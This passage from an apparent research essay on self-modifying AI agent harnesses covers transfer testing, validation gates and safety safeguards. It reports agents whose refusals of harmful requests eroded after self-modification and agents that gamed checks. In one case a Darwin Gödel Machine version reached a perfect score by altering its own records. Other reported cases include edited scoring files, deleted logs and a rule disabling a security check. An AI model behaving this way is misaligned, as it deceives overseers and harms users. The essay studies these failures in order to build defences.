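| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. In earlier rounds, it had written itself a tool that tracks scores across versions and a memory that records which changes worked and why. The notes in that memory were about papers and robots, but tracking scores and recording lessons can help with any job.

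This supports a narrower claim than transfer of skill. The new field needed its own expert grades and 50 rounds of editing before the agent was useful. The starting score of zero also makes the gain look larger, because the original task agent again failed to answer in the required format, and fixing that was part of the meta agent's achievement. The advantage mostly disappeared with more time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could also change, programs with a transferred start scored 0.640 and those with the original start scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

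ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built grader, scored 0.670. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used it as the starting task agent, and 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent raised the score to 0.700. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601, but that benchmark includes the tasks used for editing.

*RecurSciBench* (2026) is an outside test of the same system across four sciences. The system improved on physics by 5.1% after evolving on physics tasks, but did worse on physics, by 0.9% to 8.7%, after evolving on any of the other three sciences. Two other systems, EvoScientist and InternAgent-1.5, improved on physics whichever science they had evolved on. The benchmark has only 20 test tasks over the four sciences, so the differences between systems may not hold with more tasks. One success came from a rule, learned from chemistry tasks, that an agent should validate a model the same way the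 final test will score it. On a task about laminates that required extrapolation, all three runs with the rule scored higher than all three without it.

### Why a gate cannot certify a new domain

A gate scores an edit on tasks from one source. The edit might help in one target domain and do harm in another. The gate's tasks and scores are the same whichever domain is the target, so its decision is also the same, and it is wrong for one of them. Adding more selection tasks from the source only makes the estimate for that source more precise.

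In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that separates what a source score covers from what it leaves out. It applies to classifiers that answer yes or no. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of a classifier h in the source domain S, and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target domain T. For every h in a family H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The term ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree in the source domain and how often they disagree in the target domain. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when the correct answers in the two domains contradict each other.

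The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

- In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
- That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus ½ d(S, T).
- In the source, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

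Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

A validation gate estimates only ε_S, the error on the source domain. A builder could estimate the distance between the source and target domains from unscored target tasks. Estimating λ, the lowest combined error a single classifier can reach on both domains, also requires correct answers from the target, and a builder entering a new domain usually has few of those. The inequality covers yes-or-no classifiers, so it does not apply to an agent as a theorem, but a gate on an agent's edits leaves the corresponding quantities unmeasured too.

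The formula rule shows how λ can be large even when requests in the two domains look the same. Suppose 30% of requests ask for totals, the source's checker requires computed values, and a bookkeeper wants live formulas. The requests may be identical word for word, which makes the distance between the domains zero. But any agent that treats identical requests alike fails every request for totals in one domain or the other. So λ is at least 0.30, and comparing the task texts would not reveal this.

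Even with smaller values of ½ d and λ, the bound doesn't guarantee that the edits help in the target domain. Suppose ½ d is 0.10, λ is 0.08, and twenty rounds of edits lower the spreadsheet agent's source error from 0.40 to 0.25. Its target error is then at most 0.43. The bound also works with the domains exchanged, so the original version's target error lies between 0.22 and 0.58, and the edits may have made the agent worse in the target domain. To rule that out, the source error would have to fall by more than 0.36, which is twice the sum of ½ d and λ.

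The theory behind VERSE covers new tasks drawn from a single distribution, so it doesn't address transfer to very different domains. Xu takes a practical approach, mixing tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch so that an edit has to work for all of them, and then testing on five others. This makes an edit fitted to one grading scheme less likely to be selected. But the gate still measures performance in only five domains, so passing it doesn't show that an edit will work in a sixth.

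### Designing a transfer test

Only scores from the target domain can supply the missing evidence, and they are most informative when the builder can explain why the edit should work there. Both domains must have the fault that the edit repairs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) demonstrates this directly with nine sets of skills, built from 16 training failures and tested on 86 other tasks. Agents used eight of the sets on nearly every test task. They never used the ninth, which was the only set that did not improve on having no skills. A builder should therefore state in advance how the edit is supposed to work and count how often that mechanism operates in the target domain. If the mechanism never operates, a higher score there has some other cause.

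Comparing related skills with irrelevant ones helps to isolate what causes transfer. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) tested each of 12 robot tasks with skills from a related task and with skills from a mismatched one, drawing both from the same pool of files and fixing the pairs before any run. On stacking bowls, the agent scored 6.25 without skills, 15.00 with mismatched skills for swapping blocks, and 25.42 with related skills for stacking blocks. The mismatched skills therefore produced nearly half of the apparent transfer on that task.

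The target domain's score has to be trustworthy, and preferably independent of the source domain's. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged RRSI's legal tasks, APEX-Agents and half of the JobBench score, so a harness could have learned what that judge scores highly and gained on the other tasks for that reason. The gain on GDPval counts against this explanation because three different models judged it, and the engineering benchmarks used simulators. Even a careful test would mislead if the checker rewarded the wrong behavior in both domains, as the formula rule's apparent success in Claude Code suggests.

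The builder must freeze the version being tested. If the agent keeps learning in the target domain, the result measures how quickly it adapts, as in *Hyperagents*, where the frozen score was zero. The builder should also name the targets before running anything. Otherwise the builder can report only the best one, and with 14 targets and a 2.5% chance of a false gain in each, even a useless harness has a 30% chance of showing at least one gain.

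Tests of transfer need a separate baseline for extra computation, for the same reasons that comparisons within one benchmark need an equal number of attempts. RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens per attempt on legal work than the starting harness. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of its gain in other domains may come from this extra computation. Extra computation can't explain all of the gain, since all four rival harnesses used even more tokens and gained little or nothing outside the legal benchmark. Running the starting harness on the target tasks with RRSI's token allowance would directly measure how much the extra computation contributes.

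Finally, showing transfer requires testing in many domains, because an agent can succeed in one or two and still fail in most others. Suppose a builder draws k domains at random from all those of interest, and the agent improves in every one. If it would improve in a share p of all those domains, the chance of this result is p^k. Ruling out values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% gives a 95% lower bound on p of 0.05^(1/k).

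| Domains tested, all improved | Lower bound on the share that would improve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure lowers the bound considerably, to 70% for 13 successes out of 14. RRSI improved on all five benchmarks that were not used for editing, but the table's 55% bound doesn't apply to this result because Xia and colleagues did not choose the benchmarks at random. The results also came from three separate harnesses, each tested only within its own field.

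The calculation also assumes that the builder knows for certain whether the agent improved in each domain. If each domain has enough tasks to detect a real gain 80% of the time, an agent that truly improves in all 14 domains would show significant gains in all of them only 4% of the time. Estimating the average gain over domains is more practical, and the estimate is more precise when the same number of tasks covers more domains. Suppose true gains vary between domains with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the results on 15% of tasks change between versions. The standard error of the average gain is then 2.0 points with 2,350 tasks spread over 5 domains, and 1.3 points with the same number spread over 14.

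## What a passed gate leaves unmeasured

Testing an agent in more domains gives a better estimate of how often it finishes its work, but not of how it behaves along the way. A gate can block an edit only on the basis of what it scores, and the checker in the spreadsheet example scores only cells. An agent that deletes a worksheet without asking gets the same score as one that asks first, as long as the cells are right.

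An edit that discourages an agent from asking the user questions may raise its benchmark score. Benchmarks seldom include a user who can answer, so an agent that stops to ask may use up its turns and fail. Such edits would then be more likely to pass the gate, without anyone intending it.

### Twenty small losses

Suppose the spreadsheet agent at first asks before 98% of deletions. Each of twenty accepted edits then raises task success by one point and lowers the rate of asking by one point. (All these figures are illustrative.)

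| Accepted edits | Task success | Asks before deleting | Change from last version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | | |
| 1 | 61% | 97% | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 65% | 93% | −1 | −5 |
| 10 | 70% | 88% | −1 | −10 |
| 20 | 80% | 78% | −1 | −20 |

By the end, the agent deletes without asking 22% of the time, up from 2% at the start. If nobody scores this behavior, no comparison will show the change. Scoring it in every round doesn't help much if the gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Each edit lowers the score by one point, so a gate that allows a two-point drop for noise passes all twenty edits. Reliably detecting a one-point drop would take thousands of deletion requests, but about 45 are enough to detect the full 20-point drop from the original version. If the scores were exact, the same two-point tolerance measured from the original would reject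 the third edit.

Later edits can also weaken an ability the agent gained earlier. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AHE's) tested this in simulated trading. An agent made two updates while working in one kind of market and three more in other kinds. The paper compares its performance in the first market before and after those three updates. With SkillOpt, performance fell in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than for an agent that never updated (23.6%). But the average fall was 5.6 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 3.1 for the agent without updates. SkillOpt's average score over the whole benchmark still rose, so an overall score would have hidden these losses.

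### Refusals after self-modification

Several teams have measured whether agents still refuse harmful requests after a loop that did not score refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, for 20 rounds on short programming problems without changing the model. The best workflow made three independent attempts at each problem and then combined them. On a separate benchmark of requests for harmful software, the agent refused 36.3% of requests before the search and 5.6% afterwards. The share it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

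The workflow looked harmless, but Shao and colleagues found that its final step could select a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. If each of the three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would be refusals 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request probably agree more often than independent attempts would, but this rough calculation shows how a step chosen for coding accuracy could remove most refusals.

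Accumulated experience had a similar effect. A coding agent normally refused 99.4% of the harmful requests. After three rounds of software repair, with lessons from that work in its context, it refused only 54.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

A longer context might have caused this drop regardless of its content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. Every model carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o's share on a set of browser tasks rose from 37% to 50%. In a second experiment, where the memory kept growing during use, its share reached 51%, but only 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories.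 The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. In the household simulation, they tested the agents every 20 steps and found that safety fell early and never returned to its starting level.

They conclude that the agents learned to act from the memories, which recorded how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Some of the increase in unsafe responses instead reflects greater competence, because some agents had been safe partly because they had trouble producing usable output. In the same simulation, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, came from memories that mainly helped the agent format its output correctly.

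Some edits that Self-Harness kept also push an agent to act. One tells Qwen3.5 not to take more than three exploratory steps in a row without making a change or reaching a conclusion. Another tells MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file as early as possible. Both address real faults on a benchmark where a missing file means failure. Zhang and colleagues measured only pass rates, so the results don't show whether these rules also make the agents more willing to carry out a destructive request.

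The most direct evidence on skill files comes from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of tasks, each alternating three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones. The agent then attempted three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its skill library. They tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, all with the same model. Success on harmless tasks was higher than with fixed skills in 15 combinations, so a test of that alone would have shown mostly improvement. The share of malicious tasks completed was also higher in 17 combinations.

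In 15 combinations, the agent also did harm in the new session, where no task asked for it. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of such harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience makes agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, because doing harm during an innocent task is a different behavior and seems to depend mostly on having a harmful procedure to copy. SkillOpt, for example, raised the completion of malicious tasks with three of the four agents, from 43.6% to 66.2% in the largest case, but the main judge model found no harm in its new sessions.

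None of the loops in these refusal and skill experiments had a gate designed to protect safety. The results show what can happen when nobody scores refusals, but they don't show how well a gate that scored them would work.

### A perfect score without the result

Adding a safety score gives the system a new target to optimize. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the model, when its context grew very long, sometimes made up a tool's result instead of running the tool. A program checked the agent's records for signs of this and gave each version a score of up to 2. Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had changed what the agent recorded, despite an instruction to leave those records alone, so the check no longer detected invented results.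 A strict gate would have chosen this version over the one that reduced the fault.

The agent could not see the checking code and had not altered it, but the check was still weak because it relied on records produced by the agent's own editable code. Hiding the checking code did help, since Zhang and colleagues found this kind of outcome more often when the agent could read it.

An agent that can write to its scorer has a more direct way to pass the gate. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents often weakened tests or changed scoring files they could access. In other audits, agents in commercial harnesses could alter or delete their own logs.

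A score can also mislead without tampering. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past cases and customers' ratings, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. This was one run with few queries, but it shows that drift can be abrupt as well as gradual.

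### Safeguards and their limits

The stronger gate that Zhang and colleagues say Self-Harness would need for higher-stakes changes has to combine several safeguards, because each one misses something.

The scorer should be out of the agent's reach. Shah and Kathrotia recommend having the operating system keep scoring scripts, tests and logs read-only, outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it works. Read-only storage prevents direct tampering, but it would not have caught the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score. Catching it requires software outside the editable harness that records what the agent does. Neither measure helps if the scorer rewards the wrong behavior.

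The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own gate, edit budget or permissions. Shah and Kathrotia add that a modified harness should never have wider access to files, networks or other programs than the version it came from. But some dangerous edits stay within these limits. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write a lasting rule that turns off a security check, and such a rule might be an ordinary line in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

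Safety tests can act as a veto, so that no gain in task success makes up for a failure, but a pass mark can be too strict. If the original spreadsheet agent deletes without asking on 2% of deletion requests, a test that requires perfect behavior on 100 such requests would reject an equally safe candidate 87% of the time. A more useful test might run 300 requests and reject any candidate that deletes without asking more than 12 times. An agent as safe as the original would fail this test about 1% of the time. The candidate at the fourth edit in the example, which deletes without asking on 6% of requests, would fail about nine times in ten.

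A veto covers only the behaviors someone thought to test, and repeated use can lead edits to overfit the safety tests, just as they overfit selection tasks. A veto can also reject useful edits. In the trading experiments, Lin and colleagues compared an open acceptance rule with one that required improvement and checked for regressions. The stricter rule reduced harmful accepted updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. Validation agreed with later performance only about 56% of the time under both rules, so the stricter rule reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by choosing better ones.

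Tests also have to detect excessive caution. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, their agent carried out fewer harmful requests but completed fewer ordinary ones. Mao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with SafeEvolve, which uses one model to find unsafe passages in each new skill and another to remove them, and retires skills that later cause harm. The table converts their percentages into counts for 150 tasks in new sessions.

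| Version | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 32 | 80 |
| Same controls, usefulness signals only | 12 | 108 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve with extra checks on usefulness | 8 | 78 |

Controls that judged skills only by their usefulness, with no safety signal, achieved most of the reduction in harm. Adding safety signals may have prevented six more cases, but that difference is small enough to be partly chance. With the signals, 47 fewer tasks were completed, though the version with extra checks recovered some of that loss.

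Periodically comparing the agent with its original version catches slow drift that each round's test would miss. How often to compare them depends on how quickly behavior can change, and in the refund case it changed within ten rounds. The original must still run, and it provides no baseline for behavior it never had, such as using a new tool. Moving the reference point can also defeat this check. If the gate allows a five-point loss and a reviewer resets the reference each time the agent reaches that limit, four such losses add up to the same 20 points.

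A log or an archive lets a builder return to an earlier version, which limits how long a mistake lasts. But restoring a skill file doesn't restore a worksheet that the agent deleted. A rollback also has to include memories and saved skills, since Mao and colleagues' agents carried harm into new sessions through the skill library alone. The restored version needs retesting if the safety rules have changed since it was saved.

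Human review can focus on edits that affect deletion, payments, permissions or private data, and leave minor formatting rules to the automatic gate. Small edits make this easier, but reading them isn't enough. Shao and colleagues' workflow looked harmless when read. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a judge model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, with averages from 3.0 to 4.2 out of 5. Reviewers therefore need to see both the edit and how the edited agent behaves in risky situations.

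*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a loop can stay safe over many cycles without any human input.

### Changes approved in advance

US medical-device law offers one model for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

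A plan describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. It includes a modification protocol, covering data, retraining methods, tests, acceptance criteria and procedures for releasing updates, and an impact assessment of each modification's benefits and risks. Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare each modified version with the unmodified device and consider the combined effect of all the modifications, which addresses the problem of small losses adding up.

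For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would state in advance how many strokes the software must catch, and how many false alarms it may raise, on scans reserved for testing. If the retrained version did not meet both requirements, the company could not release it under the plan. Extending the software to detect tumors would fall outside the plan and require a new submission.

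The FDA guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, so a plan may not require a person to approve each one. Unlike a self-modifying agent, it requires the manufacturer to specify the changes and the tests beforehand, and an outside authority to accept them. Self-Harness has a partial equivalent in its fixed evaluator and its list of editable places, but nobody knows what an edit will contain until the proposer writes it. An agent that approved its own edits under a gate it could change would have neither a fixed standard nor an independent judge. A builder could adopt the FDA's approach by having someone outside the project approve the permitted types of edit, the safety tests and the pass marks before the loop starts. The loop would then have to pause for approval before making any useful change that nobody had foreseen.
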